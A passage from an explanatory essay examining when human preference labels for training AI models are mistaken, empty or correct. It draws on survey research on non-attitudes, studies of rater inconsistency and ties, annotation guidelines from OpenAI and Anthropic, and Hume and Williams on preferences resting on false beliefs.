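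The best-known evidence comes from American voters. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a study that asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers were least stable on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse thought a typical respondent had probably never considered this question before and never would again "except when being interviewed".

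A voter who favors private housing in 1958 and government housing in 1960 may have changed his mind, or he may never have had a view. Voters' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If their views had drifted over the years, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. The simplest explanation is that some people have firm views and the rest pick at random each time. If 6 of every 20 people have firm views and half of the other 14 match by luck, 13 will give the same answer twice. On this account, a voter who switched had no view in either year.

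Zaller and Feldman (1987) write in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that Converse meant this all-or-nothing picture only as a limiting case. They also describe a reply by the political scientist Christopher Achen, who argued that people have stable attitudes, but vague questions leave them unsure exactly what the interviewer is asking.

Zaller and Feldman suspected that many people have too many opinions. They interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked what came to mind about three policy questions. Nearly everyone had something to say, and over the two rounds about two-thirds raised points on both sides of an issue. Their respondents also gave unusually stable answers, so there was less instability to explain. They recall a man whom the researcher Jennifer Hochschild had interviewed at length. He thought the rich mostly didn't deserve their money, but he was angry at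 people who refused to work, and he couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He might well give different answers on different days, though he plainly cares about the question.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, so it depends partly on how the question is asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the standard example in 1971. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people may choose one option over another and still give a higher number to the one they rejected.

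Suppose Ana can choose between a 9 in 10 chance of winning $10 and a 1 in 10 chance of winning $90. Both gambles are worth $9 on average. She chooses the first because she will probably win something. Then someone asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, and she says $8 for the first and $15 for the second. Her prices imply that she prefers the second gamble, even though she chose the first. The usual explanation is that choosing draws her attention to the odds, while naming a price draws it to the prizes, because these are also in dollars.

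Ana may give the same two answers next week, so they are stable rather than random. No single ordering of the gambles fits both.

Researchers collect preference data as both choices and ratings. Arena has visitors choose between answers, while Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", partly because researchers can convert ratings to rankings but not rankings to ratings. That is true arithmetically, but a ranking built from Ana's prices would contradict her choices. Similarly, a rater might pick a lively answer over a thorough one, then give the thorough one a higher score.

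### Mistaken, empty or correct?

Suppose Ana has no view on the two replies to "thank you" and presses A only because the form requires a choice. One could call her label mistaken because it records that she prefers A, and she doesn't. That record is just as false as it would be if she preferred B.

Alternatively, the label is empty, because the rater had no preference for it to record. There is no right answer that the database should have stored, as there is when Ana misclicks, so changing the A to a B wouldn't improve anything. Similarly, if you make a man who has never owned a dog say whether his dog is a terrier or a spaniel, he hasn't got the breed wrong, because there is no dog.

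The label could also be correct because answering created the preference. When a waiter asks whether you want soup or salad, you may not have thought about it yet. You say soup, and now you want soup. Nobody would accuse you of misreporting, and it would be odd to require every preference to exist before someone asks about it. Wu cites some experimental support, a study in which experimenters secretly switched people's choices between faces and the switched preferences carried over into later choices. Believing that you chose something can apparently make you like it more.

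The argument about soup works when the rater forms her preference before she presses the button. If she reads both responses, compares them and settles on A, the label accurately records a preference that is a few seconds old. But Ana hadn't settled on either response before she pressed A. If she starts to prefer A afterwards, the label didn't record that preference, and pressing B might have made her prefer B.

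So "empty" seems the best description of her label, though a developer who reads it as evidence of a preference is making a mistake. The distinction has a practical side. An engineer can correct a misclick by reversing it, but can only delete an empty label or record it as a tie. (It is empty only as a record of Ana's preference. If the form had asked which answer about the cake pans was true, a coin toss could still land on the false one.)

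### Three scores for one "Hello"

How often does this happen when people label AI responses? Ghafouri and colleagues tried to find out from PRISM, in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. Some people had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four categories:

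| Category | What lies behind the score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | 1 |

One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since a reader could find the answer either balanced or evasive. A third participant gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the question, which suggested that the person hadn't read it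 properly the first time.

The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, and they acknowledge that the sample can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so their classification of all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes mostly restates that rule.

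The three scores for "Hello" may instead reflect how PRISM collected them. Participants scored up to four replies to an opening prompt together, on a slider that showed no numbers. A plain greeting could reasonably score higher next to three clumsy replies than next to three charming ones. Kirk and colleagues concede that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

A rater's score for an answer can change a lot without changing which answer the rater prefers. The person who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to the same alternative both times.

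For a second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so they looked for pairs that made the same request in different words, and judged three pairs equivalent. On those pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

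The wording probably did influence some of these people, as it does when preferences are constructed. But only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might not see that the two requests are alike. Only 5% of people gave scores that far apart on an easier pair, about where Goldman Sachs executives went to college and what they studied.

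### Which raters count as inconsistent?

The paper claims that leaving out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions, so these raters didn't necessarily contradict themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues had AI models group the prompts by theme, such as harm to children. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme and divided this by how much they varied across random prompts. They took a ratio close to 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a much lower ratio as a sign of stable ones.

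Suppose one rater gives five prompts about children scores of 5, 30, 50, 70 and 95, which have a variance of 970. If random sets of five of her scores have about the same variance, the ratio of the first variance to the second is about 1. A second rater gives the same prompts 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, which have a variance of 10, while random sets of five of her scores have a variance of about 500. Her ratio is about 0.02, so she looks extremely consistent.

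But Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. The first rater may have read each one carefully and told them apart, and the second may have seen that a prompt mentioned children and scored it high without reading further. The ratio can't distinguish careful discrimination from guessing. This might also help explain why the "consistent" half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which the paper interprets as a bias towards permissiveness among the inconsistent. (By the paper's own measure, most raters varied less within themes than random grouping would predict.)

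The 18.6% is also puzzling. To simulate a small labelling team, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with teams drawn from everyone, teams drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and teams drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. If so, it overstates the effect of filtering.

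Any two halves of the raters would reach different verdicts on some prompts, because Li and colleagues aimed to take nearly two-thirds of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a couple of votes can decide the verdict. Such a disagreement doesn't show which verdict was wrong.

### Weak preferences look like coin tosses

A rater who contradicts herself may still have a preference. Random-utility models, such as the Bradley–Terry model, assume that the appeal of each response fluctuates from one occasion to the next. On this view, someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and her occasional votes for B reflect how weak it is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this view. They think it is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences, and that training on such labels can be defensible.

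The reply is stronger than it may look, because the same repeat rate can arise whether or not every rater has a preference. Suppose every rater has a favorite and picks it 75% of the time. Two answers from the same person will then match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If instead a quarter of the raters have firm views and the rest choose at random, the match rate is also 62.5% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). That figure is close to what Converse found, and to the repeat rate when raters compared the same ChatGPT answers again three days later.

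Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, at least if equal numbers of people favor each response. On both accounts, someone who has picked A twice will pick it again 70% of the time. The predictions differ only in the fourth round, when someone who has picked A three times picks it again about 73% of the time if everyone has a weak preference, and about 79% if most people are tossing coins. Few developers will ask anyone the same question four times, and most raters would notice the repetition.

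Ghafouri and colleagues answer that random-utility models still treat alike some cases that developers should separate. A rater who always picks the response on the left will appear indifferent once the software shuffles the positions, but she isn't weighing anything. This is a good reason to record the positions. Ghafouri and colleagues also want to separate a rater who is torn from one who has no view, which is harder because both may split their answers evenly.

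Whether a rater's lack of a settled preference matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. If 73 in 100 people prefer response A to response B, but half the raters choose at random instead, about 62 in 100 labels will favor A. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1 to just under 0.5, but A still scores higher. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know which response is more popular, but not for one who wants to tailor a model to each rater, because the random labels show nothing about what half the raters prefer.

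### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Asking raters to explain their choices might seem easier, since those without a real preference should struggle to do so.

Wu's experiment suggests that raters sometimes have no settled preference. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response that the participant had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. The page didn't show the other response or say which had been A and which B. Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

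One pair of responses answered a question about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the response that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Such clear cases were a minority. AI models sorted the 200 written reasons and found that 42 matched the swapped response, while 69 matched the response the participant had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed and kept quiet.

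So a rater's later explanation is weak evidence of what she preferred, especially as the reasons people gave after undetected swaps were no shorter or slower to write than genuine ones. Asking her to explain may even change her preference. In earlier research that Wu cites, experimenters secretly reversed people's answers about politics, which shifted how those people intended to vote.

It doesn't follow that the first choice was wrong or made for no reason. The swap came after the choice, and someone can have a reason for picking one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and then forget which one she picked. If anything, the 69 reasons that matched the original response suggest that many participants did have a preference and still partly remembered it. The experiment mainly shows that people keep poor track of their choices, though Wu may be right to conclude that the way developers collect preferences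 for RLHF shapes them.

### When neither response is better

Sometimes a careful rater has no preference because the responses are equally good. For example, two programs that differ only in their variable names may be tied.

Other pairs are harder to describe. Suppose a user asks for a eulogy, and one draft is funny and affectionate while the other is solemn and dignified. Ana can't say that either is better, or that they are equally good. To test whether they are tied, we can fix one clumsy sentence in the funny draft. If the drafts had been exactly tied, Ana should now prefer the improved one. If she is still torn, they weren't tied, and philosophers would call them incomparable.

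When the form forces a choice, neither letter matches anything about the responses or about Ana. If raters split evenly between the two programs, the Bradley–Terry model correctly gives the programs equal scores. It also gives the eulogies equal scores if raters split evenly over them, but equal scores imply that any small improvement to one draft would put it ahead, which isn't true for Ana.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* and found that visitors voted for a draw 30–40% of the time. The closeness of the models' ratings made hardly any difference, although one would expect draws mainly between models of similar strength. Draws were about a third more likely than usual when the prompt was very easy or had a clearly objective answer, presumably because both models got it right. The researchers could also predict votes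 slightly better if they ignored draws when updating the ratings. A draw on a question that both models can easily answer, such as the capital of France, is little evidence of which model is stronger.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports fewer ties. Across pairs of models with plenty of votes, the median share of ties was only 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when the two models were nearly level. One possible reason for the gap is that researchers may differ on whether to count Arena's "both are bad" votes as ties. Arguably they aren't ties, since a visitor can think both answers are bad and still prefer one of them.

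Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, and not penalizing them for using it. Survey researchers have found that answers change greatly when people are allowed to say that they don't know. The option also changes what it means to choose A or B. On a form with only A and B, Ana had no accurate answer to give about the two replies to "thank you". If the form also offers "no preference" and she still chooses A, her label is a false report, because an accurate answer was available.

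A "no preference" label can be wrong too. A tired rater may choose it to avoid reading the responses, and one who slightly prefers B may decide that the preference isn't worth reporting. A single button also doesn't distinguish between responses that were tied, responses that were incomparable, and responses the rater didn't understand. Separate buttons would help if raters used them carefully.

Developers often discard "no preference" answers, as OpenAI did with ties when it trained InstructGPT. Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 have no preference. If the form forces a choice and the 50 split evenly, A wins 65 to 35, and the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores is about 0.6. If the form offers "no preference" and the developer drops those answers, A wins 40 to 10, and the gap is about 1.4. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side brings the gap back to about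 0.6. Dropping the ties is reasonable if the scores are meant to describe only people who have a preference, but not if they are meant to estimate what people in general prefer, because it leaves out the half who truthfully said they had no preference.

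## When does a label break the instructions the rater was given?

A rater who has no preference between two poems can still mark the wrong one if she was given a rule for choosing. Suppose Ana doesn't care which of two goldfish poems wins, but her employer has told her to mark the one with fewer lines. The first poem has eight lines and the second has twelve. If she marks the second, her label is wrong, and we can show this by counting the lines, without judging the poems' quality or knowing what Ana prefers.

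The label now means that one poem does better than the other under the rule, whichever one Ana prefers. A dog show judge makes this sort of claim when he compares each dog with a written breed standard and puts the spaniel first, even if he would rather take the terrier home. He can misapply a standard even if it isn't sensible, but only if it covers the case. If both goldfish poems have eight lines, Ana's rule doesn't favor either, so neither label breaks it.

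### Personal feelings or written criteria

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls instructions descriptive if they ask for the rater's own view, and prescriptive if they ask the rater to apply a view that someone else has written down. A researcher who wants to learn what different people find hateful would use descriptive instructions. A social media company enforcing a content policy would use prescriptive ones. Arena uses descriptive instructions when it asks visitors which response they prefer.

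To compare the two, the researchers recruited 60 people in Britain, divided them at random into three groups of 20, and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the first group "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to ignore what others might think. They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, gave them detailed guidelines, and told them to ignore their own feelings. They asked the third group the same question as the second but gave them only a short definition, which said a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women.

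| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is how often two labels would match if the raters kept the same overall mix of "hateful" and "not hateful" but assigned the labels at random. If 80% of labels fall on one side, random labels will match about two-thirds of the time. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 67.4% in the personal-judgment group. Its members agreed only 6.5 percentage points more than that, out of a possible 32.6, which gives a kappa of 0.20. The group with full guidelines exceeded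 chance by 22.3 points out of a possible 28.5, which gives 0.78.

The group given the short definition is the most informative. Its members were asked a prescriptive question but agreed no more than people reporting their own feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters given the short definition fell back on their own views, which makes sense because "abusive" needs about as much interpreting as "hateful". Asking raters to be objective had very little effect unless they were also told in detail what to look for.

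The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary posts. The researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and people agree more often about clear cases. Their raters also judged single posts instead of comparing two responses.

A kappa of 0.78 also doesn't show that the guidelines defined hate speech correctly. If they had defined a hateful post as one with an odd number of words, careful raters would have reached a kappa close to 1, but nobody would have learned anything about hatred. High agreement shows that raters are applying the same rule, but it may not be the rule the author intended. If they all overlook the same exception, they will agree on the wrong label.

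A rater can also break descriptive instructions, which tell her to give her own view and ignore how others might react. If a post doesn't bother her but she marks it as hateful because she expects it to offend others, her label is wrong. The mistake would be very hard to catch, because when instructions invite raters to differ, disagreement alone doesn't show whether they hold different views or one of them has made a mistake.

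### Two companies and the word "helpful"

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of training an assistant on human comparisons. The two companies had given their raters very different tasks.

OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the guidelines and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Before choosing the contractors, they had candidates rank responses and flag sensitive content, and compared the results with their own labels. The rough cutoff was 75% agreement. (This screening doesn't seem to have made the contractors more consistent with each other. They agreed 72.6% of the time, while a separate group whom OpenAI hired without any screening agreed 77.3% of the time.)

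In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. When the researchers later compared about 320 of the crowdworkers' labels with their own, the labels matched only about 63% of the time.

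A candidate with that score would have fallen well short of OpenAI's cutoff. But the other 37% isn't an error rate for Anthropic's crowdworkers, because nobody had told them to reproduce the researchers' judgments. In Coyne's terms, they were supplying independent evidence, while OpenAI's contractors were extending the designers' own judgments.

The same label could be an error at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Suppose an American asks how many players a football team has on the field. Both responses say 11, but one describes American football and the other describes soccer. OpenAI told contractors in its evaluation guidelines to be sensitive to international differences, and gave the example that "football" shouldn't mean American football. A contractor who marked the American answer as better would have broken that guideline. Most of Anthropic's data came from crowdworkers in the United States,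 who wrote their own questions. If one of them meant American football, she could hardly be wrong to find the answer about American football more helpful.

The contrast is weaker than these statements of intent suggest, because Anthropic also had some firm rules. In expanded instructions on a linked page, it told crowdworkers never to reward invented facts, websites or statistics, and its staff discussed hard cases with its regular crowdworkers on Slack. Crowdworkers still often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. Those labels broke an explicit rule, even though crowdworkers were otherwise free to interpret "helpful" for themselves. It's less clear how much to blame a crowdworker who never opened the linked page.

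### Is the rater at fault, or the guideline?

In one of Anthropic's worked examples, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. In one response, the assistant gives a price of $317 for October 8th. Anthropic calls this "a terrible response" in the instructions because the assistant couldn't have known the price. In another response, the assistant admits that it has no live information, suggests a search engine, and guesses that tickets will cost a few hundred dollars.

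Suppose Ana has read all this but marks the $317 response anyway because she likes a definite number. She has **ignored a clear rule**, and the error is hers. Her label is mistaken even though it accurately reports her preference, because she wasn't asked which response she preferred.

Ben intends to follow the rules but **misreads one**. OpenAI told its contractors that a response shouldn't assume details the user hadn't supplied, for example by proposing next weekend in an email that turns down an invitation. It made an exception for requests like "Write an email to Socrates", where the model obviously has to make something up. If Ben marks down an email to Socrates for inventing details, he has made a mistake, because his instructions allowed it. Unlike Ana, he will probably correct the mistake once someone points it out. Until then, he may repeat it on every similar request.

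A misreading is the rater's fault only if a careful reader could have avoided it, which is not always possible. In separate instructions for judging toxic text, OpenAI told contractors to rate how plausibly a response continued a passage "on a scale from 0-2", but then described a scale from 1 to 7. Further down, it referred to a response with a score of 2 as plausible, although on the 7-point scale 2 is only one step above "not at all plausible". The 0-2 scale looks like a leftover from an earlier version. Contractors had to decide which responses were plausible before they could rank them, so two careful contractors who resolved the contradiction differently could give opposite labels because of an error in the instructions.

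More often, a guideline is consistent but leaves a gap. OpenAI made an exception for responses that were "much" more helpful and only "slightly" less truthful, but it didn't define either word, and at the end of the guidelines it instructed contractors to use their best judgment. That instruction doesn't determine which label they should choose. If two contractors disagree about whether the false claim about cake pans is a slight untruth, both have done what OpenAI asked. A contractor who tosses a coin hasn't, because they haven't used their judgment.

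Röttger and colleagues call gaps in guidelines inevitable, but some are much worse than others. Early in its project, OpenAI asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful" without showing them where it would be used. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a customer-service chat but useful for training a program to detect toxicity. OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group. Two contractors who guessed differently about the setting would have answered the old question differently, and it's hard to see how either would have broken a rule.

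The hardest case is a rater who understands a word in the instructions differently from the person who wrote them. Suppose the writer of "choose the more helpful response" meant the more informative one, but Ben takes it to mean the more supportive one. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this mismatch as a fault in the measuring instrument, not as a difference in people's values, and say developers should fix it by rewriting the question. They add that checking Ben's consistency won't reveal the mismatch, because he may choose the supportive response every time, based on a stable view about something the writer didn't ask.

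Ben's label doesn't break the instructions, even though it isn't what their author wanted. We can reasonably hold a rater only to meanings that a competent reader could find in the instructions. If Ben noticed the ambiguity and had someone to ask, as OpenAI's contractors did, it's fair to say he should have found out what the author meant, since a rater's job is to give the developer what it wants. But people rarely notice that a familiar word has a second reading.

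If the author then explains in the chat room that "helpful" means "informative", and Ben gives the same label the next morning, that label is an error. OpenAI's instructions changed during its project, so its data may well contain identical judgments that followed the rules in one month and broke them in another. A reviewer who checks old labels against the latest guidelines will blame some raters for breaking rules that didn't exist when they labeled.

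### Diagnosing a vague guideline

A developer can deliberately leave the main term in its instructions undefined. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judge which response was of higher "quality" in 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined to allow personal interpretations. Two people judged each pair and could choose A, B or no preference. They gave the same answer 59% of the time, and in 19% of cases one chose A and the other chose B. A version of kappa that treats "no preference" as a partial match was 0.40.

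If one person in such a pair valued honesty and the other valued warmth, neither broke the instructions. The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the missing definition, because no group worked with a detailed one. The same people scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the preferences implied by their scores matched their direct choices only 60% of the time, which suggests that a definition wouldn't have removed all of the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the pairs people disagreed about most in one format were mostly not the ones they disagreed about in the other.

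To find the faults in a guideline before collecting thousands of labels, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, suggest breaking each category into yes-or-no questions and having several people answer all of them. They tried this on sentences from commercial documents, which experts wanted to sort by the kind of benefit on offer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. Each sentence was supposed to have only one category, but of the sentences that fitted at least one, nearly half fitted more than one.

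A sentence like "Our guard rails prevent injuries and lower your running costs" is about both safety and efficiency. Two people can agree about everything in it and still choose different categories, because the experts hadn't told them which category to choose when a sentence fits both.

The method also identifies questions on which raters repeatedly disagree when at least one of them answers yes. This may mean that the question is unclear, but Rair and colleagues accept that it may also reflect a legitimate difference of opinion. Someone still has to read the question and talk to the raters to find out which explanation applies.

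For preference labels, a developer could similarly ask raters separately which response is more truthful, which is more helpful and which is less harmful. If raters agree on all three answers but disagree on which response is better overall, the guidelines probably lack a rule for combining them. If they disagree only on which is more helpful, the developer should start by clarifying what "helpful" means.

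### When the rater is right and the rule is bad

A label can follow a clear rule and still favor the worse response. OpenAI's researchers put helpfulness first only for the training labels, and wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". So a contractor who preferred a more truthful training response to a more helpful one would have broken the rule but given the label that better matched what the researchers cared about.

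They chose the training rule because putting harmlessness first would have meant deciding when a model should refuse its users' requests, which they left for later work. But the example shows that "this response does better under the rule" and "this response is better" are separate claims, and one letter can't record both. If Ana applies a rule she thinks is bad, her label is correct under the rule, but the developer won't learn that she objects. If she departs from the rule without saying so, the developer can't distinguish her protest from Ben's misreading. She would do better to follow the rule and write a comment, or to skip the comparison if following the rule would mean rewarding something dangerous.

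Even the examples in guidelines can be mistaken. In Anthropic's flight example, crowdworkers should presumably favor the response that states it has no live prices. But the explanation for its estimate gives the journey as "roughly two-thousand miles", when Dallas is about 730 miles from Atlanta by air. A crowdworker who heeded the warning against rewarding false claims would have had grounds to mark this response down, although the other response's invented price would still be worse.

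OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. It is written for models rather than raters, but it has gaps for the same reasons that instructions to raters do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that "be helpful and safe" would be too short a rule, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. The Spec therefore includes examples of difficult requests. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a response that first demands an ethical justification counts as a violation. A rater who preferred that response would be making a mistake if she had agreed to apply the Spec, but not if someone had only asked her which response she liked.

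In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each prompt by their own preference, rather than by the Model Spec, and to explain their choices. OpenAI also had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

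The remaining 20% can't be the participants' errors, since no one had asked them to follow the Spec. Some may have arisen because the model misapplied the Spec, rather than from faults in the Spec itself. OpenAI concedes that another model might interpret the text differently, citing a line about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could mean many things.

OpenAI separated two kinds of cases. In some, the Spec's principles already supported what people wanted, but its wording had left this unclear. In others, people wanted different principles. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidance on political content.

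OpenAI produced some of these proposals by having a reasoning model suggest new wording and keeping the suggestions that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. Whereas the hate speech experiment used detailed guidelines to bring people into line with a rule, OpenAI was adjusting the rule to fit people's judgments, and a closer fit doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Participants saw one conversation at a time, but OpenAI also had to consider what would happen if its models wrote targeted political messages on a huge scale. It could be right to have a rule against such messages even if a participant was right that a particular one was harmless. OpenAI also didn't show participants its final proposals, so it doesn't know whether the new wording reflects what they meant.

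## Can a false belief about the responses make a label wrong?

A rater can follow the instructions, press the intended button, and still choose a response for a bad reason. The voter who favored the false answer about the cake pans may have done this. If the voter believed that the two pans were the same size, the vote accurately records a preference based on a false belief.

David Hume thought that even here the preference itself wouldn't be mistaken. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth. A belief represents the world, but a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, doesn't. He sees anger as a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it can't be incorrect. This is why he notoriously claims that a man who would rather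 see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason.

Hume does let us call a passion unreasonable in a loose sense when it involves a false belief. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that doesn't exist, or choose a means that won't achieve their end. Even then, Hume writes, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". He imagines longing for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. Once you convince him that it doesn't, the longing stops.

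### Petrol in the gin bottle

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams finds it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but thinks he has. If he does drink it, we can still explain his action just as we would if the bottle had held gin, and he is acting rationally relative to his false belief.

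Williams points out that we can describe the man's desire in two ways. We can say that he wants to drink what is in this bottle, which he wants only because of his false belief. Or we can say that he wants gin. There is nothing wrong with that desire, but he is mistaken in thinking that the bottle contains gin. Williams concludes that the desire gives him no reason to drink from the bottle under either description.

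Suppose a voter is about to bake a cake and has a question about pans. She reasonably wants a correct answer, and she prefers one response because she thinks it is correct. The label records only which response she picked.

Some raters choose a response for qualities they can see on the page, such as its jokes, brevity or confident tone. Learning more about the subject wouldn't change those qualities, so the raters would still have their reason for choosing the response. Many raters presumably want both accuracy and qualities like these, and they might still prefer a much clearer explanation that contains a small factual error.

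Williams also says that a person may have a reason to do something and not realize it, because he is ignorant of some closely relevant fact. A voter who never wondered whether the pans differed had no false belief about them, but if she was about to bake, the difference still gave her a reason to choose the other answer.

### Three voters and a tape measure

Hume's fruit example suggests a test, which is to show the rater the fact and see whether she switches her choice. For example, we could show the measurements of the two pans to three people who all voted for the false answer.

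Ana was about to bake, and she chose the confident answer because she believed it. After measuring her pans, she switched to the other answer. Her belief about the pans was false, and so was her judgment that the confident answer answered her question better. Her label still accurately recorded what she preferred when she voted. If Hume is right, calling her preference mistaken can only mean that it rested on a mistaken judgment.

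Ben never bakes, and he voted for the answer with the crisper tone. He looks at the measurements, shrugs and keeps his vote. If he knew all along that the pans differed, neither his preference nor his judgment is mistaken. If he had thought they were the same size, he had a false belief, but his preference didn't depend on it. (He would be making a mistake if he went on to recommend the answer to Ana.)

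Carla believed the confident answer, as Ana did. But when she sees the measurements, she says that her grandmother always swapped the two pans and that the arithmetic must be a trick. She keeps her vote, as Ben did, but her preference still rests on her mistaken judgment.

If we record only whether people switch, we will group Carla with Ben, although she cares about the truth and he doesn't. We need to know whether she would switch if she *accepted* the fact. We could ask her which answer she would want if the pans turned out to differ. She can reply without conceding anything about her grandmother, though people aren't always good at predicting what they would prefer.

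The test can also go wrong because Ana might switch to avoid looking foolish in front of the researcher. Partial corrections can mislead her too. If her chosen response contains one wrong date and the other contains three, pointing out only the error in her choice may lead her to switch to the response with more errors. A fair test would point out the errors in both responses. It would also stick to facts about them, since asking what she would prefer after more thought or argument is a more ambitious question.

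Someone with a false belief can still vote for a true answer. A person who thinks the round pan is larger will vote for the response that correctly says the pans differ, and will keep that vote once corrected.

### How well do raters check facts?

People often misjudge whether something is true, even when that is all they have to judge. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people use online research to check sentences from a set of 1,918, all taken from responses by Google's Gemini. Individual raters matched the reference answer 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%. Someone comparing two whole responses has many more sentences to check and other things to think about.

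The same research bears on how to show Carla the fact. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Search results and quoted evidence alone worked better, at least until the raters had some practice. So a researcher running the test should probably give Carla a tape measure rather than tell her that an AI found the answer false. If she switches her label after hearing the AI's verdict, she may only be deferring to the AI.

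For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one of two long responses, trying not to alter the style. Three annotators then gave their preferences. Excluding ties, they favored the response without the planted errors 76.83% of the time.

In the other 23% of cases, some of them may have missed the error, as Ana did, and others may have noticed it but liked the rest of the response enough to choose it anyway. Because the figure doesn't separate these cases, it doesn't measure how often they were wrong.

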